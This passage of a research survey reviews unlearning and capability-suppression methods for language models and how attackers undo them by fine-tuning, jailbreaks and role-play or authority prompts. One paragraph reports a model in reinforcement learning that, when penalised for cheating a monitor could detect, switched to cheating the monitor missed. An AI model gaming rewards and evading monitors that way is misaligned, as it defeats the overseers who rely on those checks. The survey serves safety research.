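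Developers also have to choose c carefully. *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2024) finds that RMU works when c is larger than the typical length of the original activations on forget text. This length varies by layer, so a developer who tries a different layer has to search for c again. The paper proposes an adaptive version that calculates c by measuring the length and multiplying it by a single setting that can serve for every layer. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) criticizes RMU for disturbing all features of the activations alike, even though dangerous and harmless subjects often share some of them.

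### Circuit breaking

Zou and colleagues kept RMU's two-part design but dropped the random target. They wanted the activations on harmful text to be as useless as possible for continuing that text, so they trained the model to make them orthogonal to the original ones, meaning at right angles to them. The forget loss is

max(0, cos(h₀(t), h(t))),

where cos is the cosine of the angle between the original and the new activations. It equals 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The maximum stops the training from pushing past a right angle. This version has no c to tune, and Zou and colleagues found that it gave the best balance between resisting attacks and keeping the model's abilities.

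The method leaves the original weights in place and trains low-rank adapters, which are small sets of extra weights. Training starts with only the forget loss, and by the end the forget and retain losses count equally.

A model that already refuses harmful requests rarely reaches the activations that the developer wants to disrupt, so Zou and colleagues deleted the requests and trained on the harmful answers alone. They put ordinary conversations in the retain set, along with example refusals for Llama-3, so that the model would still decline politely where it could, with the circuit breaker as a backup for when refusal fails.

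Zou and colleagues' method cut harmful compliance from 38.1% to 3.8% on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 76.7% to 9.8% on Mistral-7B-Instruct, averaged over plain requests and nine kinds of attack. Conversation scores hardly changed. A Mistral model that other researchers had trained against one specific attack complied 31.7% of the time and was noticeably worse at conversation. Zou and colleagues attribute the difference to the fact that their method acts on the process that produces harmful text, which is similar whichever prompt triggers it.

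This first version targeted harmful answers in general. When O'Brien and colleagues used circuit breaking against knowledge of biological threats, with adapters at six layers, it roughly matched filtering as long as nobody tampered with the weights, a strong result for a much less expensive method. They also applied it to models already trained on filtered text. The combination resisted solved examples in the prompt better than filtering alone, and performed about as well on the other tests without tampering. Circuit breaking can also impair a model's use of dangerous text in its prompt, which filtering cannot do. A developer who filters therefore has little reason not to suppress as well.

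### Training against simulated attacks

The methods so far train the model on unaltered text. Adversarial methods also simulate attempts to undo the safeguard and train the model to withstand them.

Latent adversarial training simulates an attacker who alters the model's activations. At each training step, the program searches for small changes to the activations that would make the model produce the unwanted text, applies them, and trains the model to behave well anyway. O'Brien and colleagues combined this with circuit breaking, using four search steps for every training step. The combination performed about as well overall as circuit breaking alone, though it tended to be stronger against some attacks through the prompt. In the timings by Ling and colleagues, adding latent adversarial training to RMU raised the training time on Zephyr-7B from about a minute and a half to more than 16 minutes,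 which is still trivial compared with pretraining.

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, simulated an attacker who changes the weights. Their method, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), begins with a model that already has some safeguard and then repeats these steps:

1. Choose several simulated attacks, each of which fine-tunes the current model for a few steps to bring the capability back.
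2. Measure how well each attack has worked.
3. Estimate which change to the weights before the attack would have made the attacks less successful.
4. Make that change, while a retain loss keeps predictions and activations on ordinary text close to what they were.

Computing step 3 exactly would require tracing the effect of every weight through the whole attack. TAR approximates the result by treating each attack as a fixed shift added to the starting weights.

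The measure in step 2 was crucial. Tamirisa and colleagues first tried to maximize the attacker's loss. The model learned to make that loss spike during the first few steps of fine-tuning, but the attacker then quickly recovered. Maximizing the entropy of the attacked model's predictions, a measure of how evenly the model spreads probability over possible tokens, worked better. It eventually obstructed the simulated attacker throughout the fine-tuning run. They reported resistance to hundreds of steps of fine-tuning in tests with up to 26 different attacks.

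O'Brien and colleagues decided in 2025 not to use TAR because it was expensive and delicate. They cite earlier tests by two other teams in which TAR struggled to resist fine-tuning and left models less fluent and worse at unrelated tasks. They also consider circuit breaking with latent adversarial training an algorithm similar to TAR, but with a different simulated attacker.

### How the older methods do now

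RMU is still the usual point of comparison. On two larger models, *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* compared its own method only with RMU, and reports slightly better results both in forgetting and on MMLU. The comparison by Ling and colleagues, from October 2026, is more revealing because it includes a test of how models answer harmless questions that follow hazardous ones. They put a WMDP question before an MMLU question and scored only the MMLU answer. In the table, all scores are percentages, averaged over ten runs, and guessing would give 25.

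| Model and method | WMDP biology (lower is better) | MMLU | MMLU after a WMDP question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, original | 63.7 | 58.1 | 55.9 |
| Gradient ascent | 27.3 | 27.0 | 25.6 |
| Gradient ascent with a retain loss | 27.6 | 50.8 | 27.1 |
| RMU | 28.6 | 56.5 | 29.5 |
| RMU with latent adversarial training | 30.6 | 57.5 | 24.5 |
| RA² | 29.8 | 56.6 | 42.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, original | 76.2 | 72.9 | 73.0 |
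| Gradient ascent | 36.8 | 36.2 | 26.2 |
| Gradient ascent with a retain loss | 29.1 | 53.1 | 34.3 |
| RMU | 36.3 | 57.3 | 44.5 |
| RMU with latent adversarial training | 31.9 | 58.6 | 46.9 |
| RA² | 31.0 | 66.6 | 50.6 |

Judged only by the ordinary MMLU score, RMU seems to do little damage to Zephyr-7B, a model from 2023. On the newer and more capable Qwen3-8B, it lowers that score by more than 15 points. Ling and colleagues were promoting a rival method and may not have found the best settings for RMU, but Xiao and colleagues saw similar damage on Llama-3.1-8B. RMU lowered that model's MMLU score from 65.1% to 52.8% when the target was computer security, and to 45.5% when it was biology. The small losses that Li and colleagues reported in 2024 may therefore not carry over to current models.

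The last column shows damage that the standard tests miss. After RMU, Zephyr-7B did little better than guessing on ordinary exam questions that followed a dangerous one. Harmless prompts can have the same effect, so the damage isn't limited to people who ask dangerous questions. Zephyr-7B with RMU could still say that chlorophyll makes plants green, but when Ling and colleagues put a short preface about a biosecurity review before the same question, it answered "This is a saaaa". A safety officer or a vaccine researcher would often run into this problem.

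RA², the method that Ling and colleagues propose, reduces the problem by moving the activations to where later layers can still process them. It stores 5,000 reference points from the model's processing of ordinary text and pulls the activations for each token of forget text towards the nearest three. When the team instead pushed the activations away from those points, the model forgot just as much biology, but its score on harmless questions after dangerous ones fell from 43.0% to 24.0%. Much of the damage therefore comes from where the activations end up and is not necessary for forgetting. RA² also needs careful settings. Reducing the weight of its retain loss from 260 to 80 lowered the same score to 29.3% but barely changed the ordinary MMLU score, so a developer who checked only MMLU would have missed the damage.

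### Forgetting everything except one subject

Every method so far needs examples of what the model should forget, and attackers look for prompts unlike those examples. Sasaki and colleagues showed this with a gradient-ascent baseline trained on 40,000 harmful examples. On all four models, it cut compliance with plainly worded harmful requests to zero, but jailbreaks worked between 21% and 42% of the time. The models' internal activity suggests that a jailbreak moves a harmful request into the region where the model handles ordinary requests, which the unlearning never reached.

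Their alternative, Exclusive Unlearning, requires only a description of what to keep. The model generates about 40,000 varied texts as a sample of everything it knows. Training then lowers the log-probability, log p(x), that the model assigns to these texts, which pushes it towards predicting every token with equal probability. At the same time, ordinary fine-tuning on a chosen subject, such as answers to medical questions, preserves the model's knowledge of that subject. A parameter λ between 0 and 1 sets the balance between forgetting and keeping. Text from Wikipedia or a general web collection worked less well than the model's own text, probably because it reflects the model's knowledge less directly.

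The team tested models with one to seven billion parameters. Unlearning reduced the share of jailbreaks that succeeded from between 10% and 53% to at most 0.3%. Average scores on four medical exams stayed within about three points of the original, and the results were stable over a wide range of λ. To avoid gibberish, the system returns a fixed refusal if the model's predictions on a request are nearly uniform, which it treats as a sign that the subject has been forgotten.

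The model loses almost all its abilities outside the retained subject. The largest model's score on a set of school mathematics problems fell from 71% to 0.4%, and its MMLU score fell from 44% to 23%. This might suit a hospital or a tutoring company, but it rules the method out for a general assistant. The method would also be a poor way to separate dangerous knowledge from harmless knowledge within one field, because the model tends to keep its ability to handle text close to the retained subject. A model that keeps medicine would probably keep a good deal of virology. The suppression is also easy to reverse, since fine-tuning on 400 ordinary examples raised the success rate of attacks to about 40%.

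### Changing the less prominent directions

In May 2026, Xiao and colleagues proposed a method meant to make unlearning last. They first examined how activations vary from token to token. Most of the variation lies along a few directions, called the dominant principal components, and the rest is spread over many minor ones. Existing unlearning methods mostly change the dominant components, and further training easily reverses those changes.

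Minor Component Unlearning therefore takes the dominant directions out of the calculation:

1. Run the original model on the forget set and record its activations.
2. Compute the average activation vector and the directions of greatest variation around it, for a total of K directions.
3. Before computing the forget loss, subtract from each activation vector h its part along those directions: h − Σ⟨h, vₖ⟩vₖ, where each vₖ is one of the K directions, with length 1, and ⟨h, vₖ⟩ measures how far h extends along it.
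4. Train with an existing forget loss, such as RMU's, on what remains.

The best version combined a relative of circuit breaking with an earlier technique, Collapse of Irrelevant Representations, which removes dominant directions from each weight update. It reduced Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on computer security questions from 57.6% to 25.9% and on biology questions from 64.0% to 22.8%. MMLU accuracy stayed within one percentage point of its original 65.1%, a great improvement on plain RMU.

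But most of that improvement comes from the earlier technique. Without the new step, the model forgot slightly more and scored about the same on MMLU. Adding the new step to plain RMU for computer security lowered MMLU from 52.8% to 49.3%. The new step helps only when someone fine-tunes the model to bring the knowledge back, and even then it depends on K. In biology, every tested value from 4 to 32 helped, but with K = 2 the model recovered more than it did without the new step. The K = 2 version had the lowest biology score before the attack, so a developer who chose K by that score would have picked the setting least resistant to the attack.

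## The case for acting while the model is being trained

Filtering depends on finding the relevant text before training, and suppression after training has to remove knowledge that has already spread through the network. Some researchers try to avoid both problems by changing the training itself. They confine what the model learns about a subject to a part they can delete, train a new model to copy one whose capability they have already suppressed, or train against the capability at intervals during pretraining. These methods take more computing or engineering than a quick round of unlearning, and most of the evidence comes from small models.

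### Confining a subject to removable parameters

In ordinary training, any passage can change any weight. After the model predicts a stretch of text, the training program computes a gradient, which indicates how to change each weight to reduce the loss. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) proposed blocking parts of the gradient depending on what the text is about. If virology text can change only a reserved block of weights, the developer can delete that block before release, which should remove most of the model's knowledge of virology.

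A developer with good enough labels to do this could simply filter the text instead. The argument for routing is that it may still work when the labels are incomplete, through an effect that Cloud and colleagues call absorption:

1. Training on the labelled virology text builds up features in the reserved block that help to predict virology in general.
2. When the model reads virology text that nobody labelled, those features are already active and reduce its errors.
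3. Smaller errors leave less for the rest of the network to learn.

In one of their experiments, this spread to related words. They trained a model with 303 million parameters and, whenever the next word was "California", let the model learn from it only through a single number in its activations. After training, the words most closely tied to that number included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", although they had not restricted learning from any of those words.

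They also trained a model with 28 million parameters on children's stories and tried to remove its knowledge of the fifth that mentioned forests, trees or woodlands. When they labelled only some of these stories, routing removed more of that knowledge than filtering did, even after they retrained the model on 64 of the unwanted stories. Routing also made the model worse at other stories, especially when they routed more text. When they labelled all of the unwanted stories, filtering resisted retraining best.

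Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a version called Selective Gradient Masking. It treats text in one of three ways, depending on its label:

- On text labelled as belonging to the forget domain, the model makes its predictions with all its weights, but only the reserved weights change.
- On text that clearly belongs to the retain domain, the program sets the reserved weights to zero, so that the rest of the network learns to work without them.
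- On everything else, training proceeds normally and all the weights can change.

After training, the developer permanently sets the reserved weights to zero. The earlier version of the method blocked the gradient partway through the network, which disrupted learning elsewhere and let some unwanted knowledge through. The new version computes the whole gradient and then discards the parts that apply to protected weights.

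To measure how much knowledge leaks, Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 64 million parameters on stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the forget domain. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After deletion, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had seen only 965,000 Spanish tokens, so the leakage was 0.7% of the unlabelled tokens. A filter that missed the same text would have let the model learn from all of it. Leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled, and it was lower in larger models, although even the largest was tiny.

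They also checked which weights unlabelled text tends to change. With all masking turned off, Spanish text changed the reserved weights far more than English text did, as absorption predicts. But the other weights changed by similar amounts for both languages, so the size of the changes cannot fully explain why so little knowledge of Spanish ended up in them.

A more realistic test used English Wikipedia and a model with 254 million parameters. Biology articles made up 3.7% of the text. Shilov and colleagues compared their method with a weak filter, which removed only those articles, and a strict one, which also removed medicine, chemistry and the environment. In the table, a penalty of 95% means an unfiltered model could do equally well with 5% of the training compute. The last column shows how much biology text was needed to return the model's biology loss to that of an unfiltered model.

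| Method | Penalty on biology | Penalty on related subjects | Penalty on general knowledge | Biology tokens to recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% | 92 million |
| Selective Gradient Masking | 99% | 38% | 5% | 92 million |

The filtered models improved on general knowledge (a negative penalty) because they were trained with the same compute on more text about other subjects. Masking preserved more knowledge of medicine and chemistry than the strict filter did, and it removed slightly more knowledge of biology. An unfiltered model treated with RMU, a method for suppressing knowledge after training, regained the suppressed knowledge after only 13 million tokens of further training.

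On this evidence, isolation is about as durable as filtering. The table may slightly overstate isolation's durability, because a model that is worse at everything also relearns more slowly. Shilov and colleagues compared their model with a weakly filtered one that they had stopped training early, when it had the same general loss, and the two converged in the later stages of fine-tuning. These results all measure loss, because the models were too small for a test like WMDP.

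### One training run, two models

The model still has the capability until the developer deletes the reserved weights. A company could therefore train one model and offer the full version to vetted virologists and the reduced version to everyone else.

This requires the full model to be good at the subject, but the full model in the Wikipedia experiment was not good at biology. Its penalty on biology was 85% even before deletion, because biology articles could change only a small fraction of its weights. Shilov and colleagues then tried a looser version, which reserved more weights for biology and let biology text change some shared weights too. The penalty was 30% before deletion and 88% afterwards, so the full model was much better at biology than in the first version, but the reduced model also knew somewhat more.

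*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for this purpose called gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM). GRAM adds several small modules to each layer of the network, one for each restricted subject. When the model trains on virology, the virology module is active and learns from every batch, while the shared part of the network learns from only some. On general text, GRAM occasionally switches on a random module so that the shared part learns to work with or without it. After training, the developer can switch each module on or off.

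They trained models with 800 million parameters on 16 billion tokens of general text and code, plus about 40 million tokens on each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. Filtering needed five training runs to produce five versions, one with none of these subjects and four with one each, while GRAM needed only one run. GRAM's versions performed similarly to the filtered models on general text and on both the included and the excluded subjects. They also resisted relearning about as well when the team fine-tuned them on half a million tokens of a missing subject. Turning on several modules at once worked too, so four modules give 16 possible combinations.

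A simpler method did equally well in the main comparison. It pretrains on filtered text and then trains a small adapter, a set of extra weights, for each restricted subject. GRAM had the advantage when several adapters were active, because they interfered with one another, and when labels were unreliable. When Roland and colleagues labelled only half of the data, GRAM's loss on the forbidden subjects matched that of an ordinary model that was 60% of the way through training. For both filtering and adapters, the figure was 85%. A developer who trusts its labels and needs only one or two versions therefore has little reason to choose GRAM.

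The team also trained models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and GRAM's results stayed close to filtering's across the range. With both methods, the gap between performance on permitted and forbidden subjects widened as models grew. The evidence is weakest for the largest models, since the team trained only one of each kind at 2 billion and 5 billion parameters. At 5 billion, GRAM's result on the subject it was meant to keep departed from the trend, which the team attributes to GRAM's settings.

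The researchers also did not test whether the separation survives post-training, which every commercial model goes through. Anthropic, which collaborated on the research, says it has not used GRAM in any production model and is not sure it ever will.

### Adding removable parts to a finished model

These methods come too late for a developer that has already finished pretraining. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, tried to move hazardous knowledge within finished models of about 26 to 35 billion parameters. They used mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. Their method, REX, works as follows:

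1. In each layer, find the eight experts that the router picks more often for hazardous text than for ordinary text. Copy them as new experts and weaken the originals.
2. Continue training on both kinds of text. Hazardous text changes only the new experts, and ordinary text changes only the old ones. Extra terms in the loss teach the router to send hazardous tokens to the new experts.
3. Remove the new experts and apply a light round of RMU to what remains.

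Putting the experts back gives the full version. The original open-weight model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, scored 83.2% on WMDP's biology questions, compared with 80.8% for the full version and 32.4% for the reduced one. On MMLU, the original scored 82.4% and the reduced version 77.2%.

Jin and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions, without life-science material. The reduced version's biology score rose to only 42.8%, while the score of a model treated with RMU alone rose from 44.1% to 78.3%. However, they fine-tuned REX with the new experts in place and removed them again afterwards, so that the experts could absorb whatever biology came back. A developer can do this in its own post-training, but someone who downloads the reduced version does not have those experts, so the comparison provides little evidence about tamper resistance.

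Some of the removal also depends on RMU. On another model, Intern-S2, taking out the new experts lowered the biology score only from 79.4% to 64.3%, and RMU then lowered it to 29.6%. Fine-tuning may undo this second drop as easily as it undoes RMU elsewhere.

Gradient routing can also target behaviour. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, rewarded an 8-billion-parameter model for solving arithmetic puzzles in code, with a monitor that could detect only one of three ways to cheat. When they penalised the cheating the monitor detected, the model switched to a kind the monitor missed, which it used in about 26% of attempts. When they instead routed the training updates from flagged attempts to removable weights and then deleted those weights, cheating of every kind fell almost to zero.

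### Distilling a suppressed model

In Lee and colleagues' Korean experiment, the copy that started from random weights later learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. This suggests that developers can make unlearning last by suppressing the capability in one model and then training a new model to imitate it.

Distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce the output probabilities of another, the teacher. In the Korean experiment, the teacher was a model that had never been trained on Korean, which a developer would not normally have. Lee and colleagues therefore tested teachers that had learned Korean and then gone through ordinary unlearning. The student is trained on the original text, including the Korean, but it learns to match the teacher's predictions instead of the words that come next in the text. On Korean text those predictions are nearly useless, so the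 student learns little from them, and it has no earlier knowledge of Korean to recover.

They tried this with three unlearning methods, including RMU, on both Korean and arithmetic. In every case, the student relearned the unwanted skill more slowly than its teacher, and sometimes almost as slowly as a model trained on perfectly filtered data. The results depended on the quality of the unlearning. In arithmetic, RMU left the teacher with only 62% accuracy on the skills it was meant to keep, and distillation helped less than with a better teacher.

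Training a student from scratch is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the suppressed model and repairing it by distillation. They call this Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs (UNDO). The student's starting weights are

(1 − α) · w + α · β · N,

where w stands for the suppressed model's weights, N is random noise, β sets the scale of the noise and α sets how much of the old model to discard. With α = 0, the student starts as an exact copy of the suppressed model. With α = 1 and β = 1, it starts from scratch. As α rises, the student resists relearning better but takes longer to repair.

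At its strongest setting, UNDO was as robust as retraining on perfectly filtered data, while using 60% to 80% of the compute and labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining text. But that compute is in addition to the original training run, and Lee and colleagues stopped the repair once the student had regained 95% of the teacher's performance on the retain domain.

They then tested UNDO on Gemma-2-2B, a public model with about two billion parameters, using WMDP's biology and computer security questions. It slowed relearning in both subjects, but MMLU scores fell by 4.88% on average, and some other methods balanced robustness and general ability about as well. Lee and colleagues suspect they repaired the model too little, since they used only 0.015% as much text as its original training data. A company with more compute might do better, but this experiment does not show that it would.

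The method makes most sense for companies that already distil large models into smaller, cheaper ones. They would only have to suppress the capability in the large model before distilling it, and they could keep an unsuppressed copy for trusted users.

### Suppression during pretraining

Gradient ascent usually ruins a finished model, as the results on Zephyr-7B showed. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) found that it does much less damage when applied in small amounts during pretraining. Glarou and Jaggi used medicine as the proxy domain, as Rathi and Radford had.

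DETER begins with an ordinary document filter. A classifier ranks web documents by medical content, and the developer removes the highest-ranked ones, which make up 20% of all tokens. The model pretrains on the rest. After every 50 ordinary training steps, the program takes one step of gradient ascent on the most medical of the removed documents, which makes the model worse at predicting them.

Glarou and Jaggi suggest that ordinary training keeps restoring the model's useful predictions on other subjects while the gradient ascent steps worsen its medical ones. At the smallest scale they tested, gradient ascent balanced general loss and resistance to fine-tuning better than six more elaborate objectives, such as making the model's predictions as uncertain as possible.

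They trained models with 113 million to 1.03 billion parameters and then fine-tuned them on PubMed, a collection of medical research. The table gives the results for the largest size. Its first three columns of figures show the change in loss before fine-tuning, relative to an unfiltered model. The biology and medicine columns measure how badly the model predicts correct answers to exam questions. The last column shows how many PubMed tokens the model needed to match the unfiltered model's loss on other PubMed text.

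| Method | General text (lower is better) | Biology questions (lower is better) | Medical questions (higher is better) | PubMed tokens to recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | −0.02 | +0.44 | +1.27 | 0.10 million |
| Document filtering, then RMU | +0.06 | +1.13 | +4.69 | 0.15 million |
| Token filtering | +0.06 | +1.01 | +3.04 | 0.23 million |
| DETER | +0.01 | +0.59 | +4.09 | 2.09 million |

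DETER took about 20 times as much fine-tuning to undo as document filtering and nine times as much as token filtering, and it harmed performance on biology less than token filtering did. RMU produced the highest medical loss before fine-tuning but added little resistance to fine-tuning. DETER's advantage over document filtering grew with model size, from about 3 times in the smallest model to 4, 13.5 and then 20 times in the larger ones. The last two figures are not perfectly comparable, because Glarou and Jaggi used weaker suppression at the largest size.

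Training programs keep running averages of past gradients to set the size of each update. In the smallest model, suppression worked better when it and ordinary training kept separate averages. A developer who measured only medical loss would have chosen shared averages, because medical loss then rose by 10.99 instead of 0.47. But almost all of the extra loss disappeared within the first few steps of fine-tuning, and the loss on biology papers rose by 25.60 with shared averages, compared with 0.57 with separate ones.

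In the model with 521 million parameters, starting suppression 60% of the way through pretraining gave 16 times the resistance of filtering, slightly more than the 13.5 times from starting at the beginning. But it also harmed biology more. By contrast, Rathi and Radford found filtering much less effective when they started it late.

The resistance is still small in absolute terms. Two million tokens is about 0.01% of the largest model's training text, and O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models on up to 305 million tokens. The token counts also cannot be compared with those from the Wikipedia experiment, where even weak filtering resisted fine-tuning for 85 million tokens, because the subjects, models and fine-tuning procedures all differed. Glarou and Jaggi's unfiltered model had learned medicine from web pages, so a filtered model could probably catch up with it on PubMed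 partly by learning the style of research papers.

The test covered one harmless subject, with a single pretraining run for each model, and did not include Selective Gradient Masking. DETER's lead over token filtering also depends on the measure. Glarou and Jaggi kept fine-tuning the two largest models well past the point of recovery, until the fine-tuning text amounted to 0.08% of the pretraining text. By then, the models trained with DETER and with token filtering did about equally well on medical questions, and token filtering had caught up sooner in the larger model. The two methods could complement each other, since DETER can take its ascent steps during training on token-filtered text, but Glarou and Jaggi left that combination for future work.

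## Is suppressed knowledge gone or only hidden?

Suppressing a capability after training can lower a model's exam score on a forbidden subject to about chance. Supporters of filtering doubt that such a score means much, because they suspect that the knowledge is still in the weights and the extra training only keeps it out of the model's answers. If so, someone who undoes the suppression can recover the knowledge without having any of it beforehand, whereas someone with a filtered model has to find the missing text and train the model on it.

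### The relearning test

A model that never learned a fact and one that can't retrieve it will both answer questions about it wrongly. The relearning test distinguishes them by fine-tuning the model on some of the forgotten facts, or on unrelated text. If the model then recalls other forgotten facts that the text did not contain, its weights must already have held them.

Suppose a developer wants a model to forget 1,000 facts about a fictional country. On four-choice questions about them, the model scores 70% before unlearning and 30% afterwards. A tester sets aside 200 of the facts, fine-tunes the unlearned model on the other 800, and asks it only about the 200. The model now scores 62%.

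- Unlearning removed 70 − 30 = 40 points.
- Fine-tuning restored 62 − 30 = 32 points.
- The share of lost accuracy recovered is 32 / 40 = 80%.

One could instead divide the final score by the original one, which gives 62 / 70, or 89%. This makes the unlearning look less effective, because even a model that recovered nothing would get 30 / 70, or 43%.

The test works only if nobody could deduce the 200 facts from the 800. Fine-tuning also gives the model practice with that kind of question, which can raise its score without restoring any facts. The best control is a model that never saw any of the 1,000 facts. If the same fine-tuning raises that model's score from 25% to 31%, then about 6 of the 32 points probably don't come from hidden knowledge. Most of the studies below lack this control.

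### Evidence up to 2024

The suspicion that suppressed knowledge is only hidden predates most unlearning methods. O'Brien and colleagues open their paper with a passage from a 2023 study in which Jain and colleagues concluded that "fine-tuning rarely alters the underlying model capabilities". According to Jain and colleagues, fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" on top of what the model could already do, and a little more fine-tuning on a relevant task revives the old capability.

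Deeb and Roger tested this on unlearning in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024). They fine-tuned unlearned models on some of the forgotten facts and asked about the rest, choosing facts that reveal little about one another. One dataset lists twentieth-century events and their dates, since knowing the year of one event rarely helps with another. Accuracy on the held-out facts returned to 88% of its level before unlearning. The 88% is the second kind of percentage in the example above, so the share of *lost* accuracy that came back was somewhat lower, but still large. Yoon and colleagues cite another of Deeb and Roger's results, in which a model that had unlearned the business questions in MMLU recovered after fine-tuning on unrelated subjects such as chemistry.

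*An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* recovered most of the capabilities that unlearning had supposedly removed, in one case by fine-tuning on only ten unrelated examples. Ten such examples could not have taught a model the answers to hundreds of questions about biology and computer security. The paper also found that jailbreaks earlier researchers had reported as useless against unlearned models could succeed when applied carefully. It concluded that unlearning and ordinary refusal training may not be as different as their names suggest.

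### Why unrelated text brings knowledge back

Researchers call it benign relearning when fine-tuning a model on harmless text restores forgotten material. The obvious explanation was that the text restores the material because the two are related. Yoon and colleagues describe an experiment in which other researchers made a model unlearn a passage from a Harry Potter novel, then fine-tuned it on general descriptions of the characters. Afterward, the model could reproduce the passage. In a later benchmark that sorted fine-tuning texts by how close they were to the forgotten subject, closer texts reportedly restored more.

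Yoon and colleagues found a flaw in that comparison. The benchmark trained on each set of text once, so larger sets got more training steps. When they gave every set the same number of steps and recorded the highest recovery at any point, most of the advantage of related text disappeared. In the Harry Potter test, meaningless placeholder Latin worked about as well as descriptions of Harry Potter.

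They then looked for another cause, using TOFU, a collection of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. They taught a model with seven billion parameters all of it and then made it unlearn ten of the authors. The test was whether the model could still give an author's full name when asked, for example, who was born in Kuwait City on a certain date. They tried two kinds of fine-tuning text:

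- The first had questions about the same authors that did not ask for their names, such as where a particular author was born.
- The second asked for full names in the same form as the test, but for different authors.

The team measured how alike two sentences look by counting the single-character edits needed to turn one into the other, dividing by the length of the longer sentence, and subtracting the result from 1. Similarity to the test questions averaged 0.45 for the second set and 0.23 for the first.

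With all three unlearning methods the team tried, fine-tuning on the second set restored more of the forgotten names than fine-tuning on the first. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, the first set restored no names however long the fine-tuning ran, while the second needed only a few updates to restore names. This is odd because only the first set contained the forgotten names, which appeared in its questions. The unlearning seems to have taught the model to avoid a certain form of answer, and fine-tuning on answers of that form about other authors removed the avoidance.

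This also suggests a remedy, which is to reword the forget set into many different sentence structures before unlearning. Yoon and colleagues tried this and report less benign relearning, faster forgetting and less damage to other abilities. But the author profiles in TOFU all use a few stock sentence forms, and the model had learned them from a short round of fine-tuning. Sentence structure may matter less for a subject like virology, which a model learns during pretraining from many kinds of text.

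Routine fine-tuning can have the same effect. In one case, 400 ordinary examples undid much of Exclusive Unlearning's protection against jailbreaks. Fine-tuning can also weaken refusal training. As a baseline, Sasaki and colleagues fine-tuned four small models only on answers to medical questions, as a hospital might. On Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the success rates of their two sets of jailbreaks rose from 18% and 10% to about 60%. Jailbreaks also worked more often on both OLMo models, but little changed on the smallest Llama model, where they already succeeded half the time. All four models complied more often with plainly worded harmful requests.

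These last figures are weaker evidence about knowledge than the tests with held-out facts. A model can comply with many harmful requests, such as one for an insulting letter, without any special knowledge, so a higher rate may show only that it refuses less often. Jin and colleagues avoided this problem by testing RMU with exam questions, and ordinary instructions restored most of the biology score that RMU had removed.

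### Getting answers out without retraining

Fine-tuning requires access to the weights or to a company's fine-tuning service. In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft tested whether prompts alone could recover unlearned knowledge. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on the TOFU authors and then applied four unlearning methods. A second model wrote prompts to draw out the forgotten answers, using tactics such as role-play, claims of authority and rewording, and rewrote the prompts that failed. A third model scored each reply from 0 to 1 by how much of the correct answer it revealed, and any score above 0.2 counted as a leak.

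The table compares the leaks with forget quality, a standard score that is close to 1 when a model's behaviour on the forgotten questions statistically resembles that of a model that never saw those authors. SimNPO and AltPO are variants of NPO.

| Method | Forget quality | Leaks when asked directly | Leaks on multiple choice | Average leaks, eight kinds of prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.919 | 77.5% | 47.5% | 72.8% |
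| SimNPO | 0.999 | 80.0% | 50.0% | 74.7% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 80.0% | 45.0% | 75.3% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 82.5% | 70.0% | 84.3% |
| No unlearning | – | – | – | 87.5% |

By this count, even the method with a nearly perfect score leaked almost as often as a model that had unlearned nothing. In *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (2026), a Microsoft Research post about the study, Gupta and colleagues describe a gap between seeming to forget information and resisting its recovery. Multiple-choice questions drew out the least information, which is a problem because the field relies heavily on multiple-choice exams.

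However, the leak rates are probably too high. When Gupta and colleagues checked ten replies by hand, they agreed with the automatic judge on seven. In one of the other three, the model made up an answer, saying that an author's parents were an architect and a journalist when they were a florist and a game developer, and the judge scored this as a clear leak. Some answers are also easy to guess. In the paper's main example, a model with a forget quality of 0.999 correctly says that Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City, but a model that had never read about him might well give the same answer.

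Other replies are stronger evidence of recovery. One unlearned model stated that the same author had won the Prix Goncourt, in nearly the exact words of the training text. But we can't tell how much of the 73% to 84% is real recovery without running the same attacks on a model that was never trained on the authors. Calculating forget quality requires such a model, but the paper gives no leak rate for it. The attacks also covered only 40 questions about two authors.

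Translation seemed to recover much less. When the team asked the same questions plainly in seven other languages, only 33 of 1,116 replies (about 3%) counted as leaks. But the test scored replies by the words they shared with the correct answer, so it may have missed correct answers in other scripts. It found no leaks in Arabic, Hindi or Japanese. Gupta and colleagues warn against comparing the two rates directly.

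### Looking inside unlearned models

Researchers can also look for the knowledge directly. Shone and Dunlap examined public models to which other teams had applied unlearning methods, meant to make the models forget computer security (*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, 2026). They studied individual neurons, small units inside each layer that become active on certain text and add a fixed vector to the model's internal activity. They conclude that most of the unlearning methods they tested appear to hide hazardous knowledge instead of removing it.

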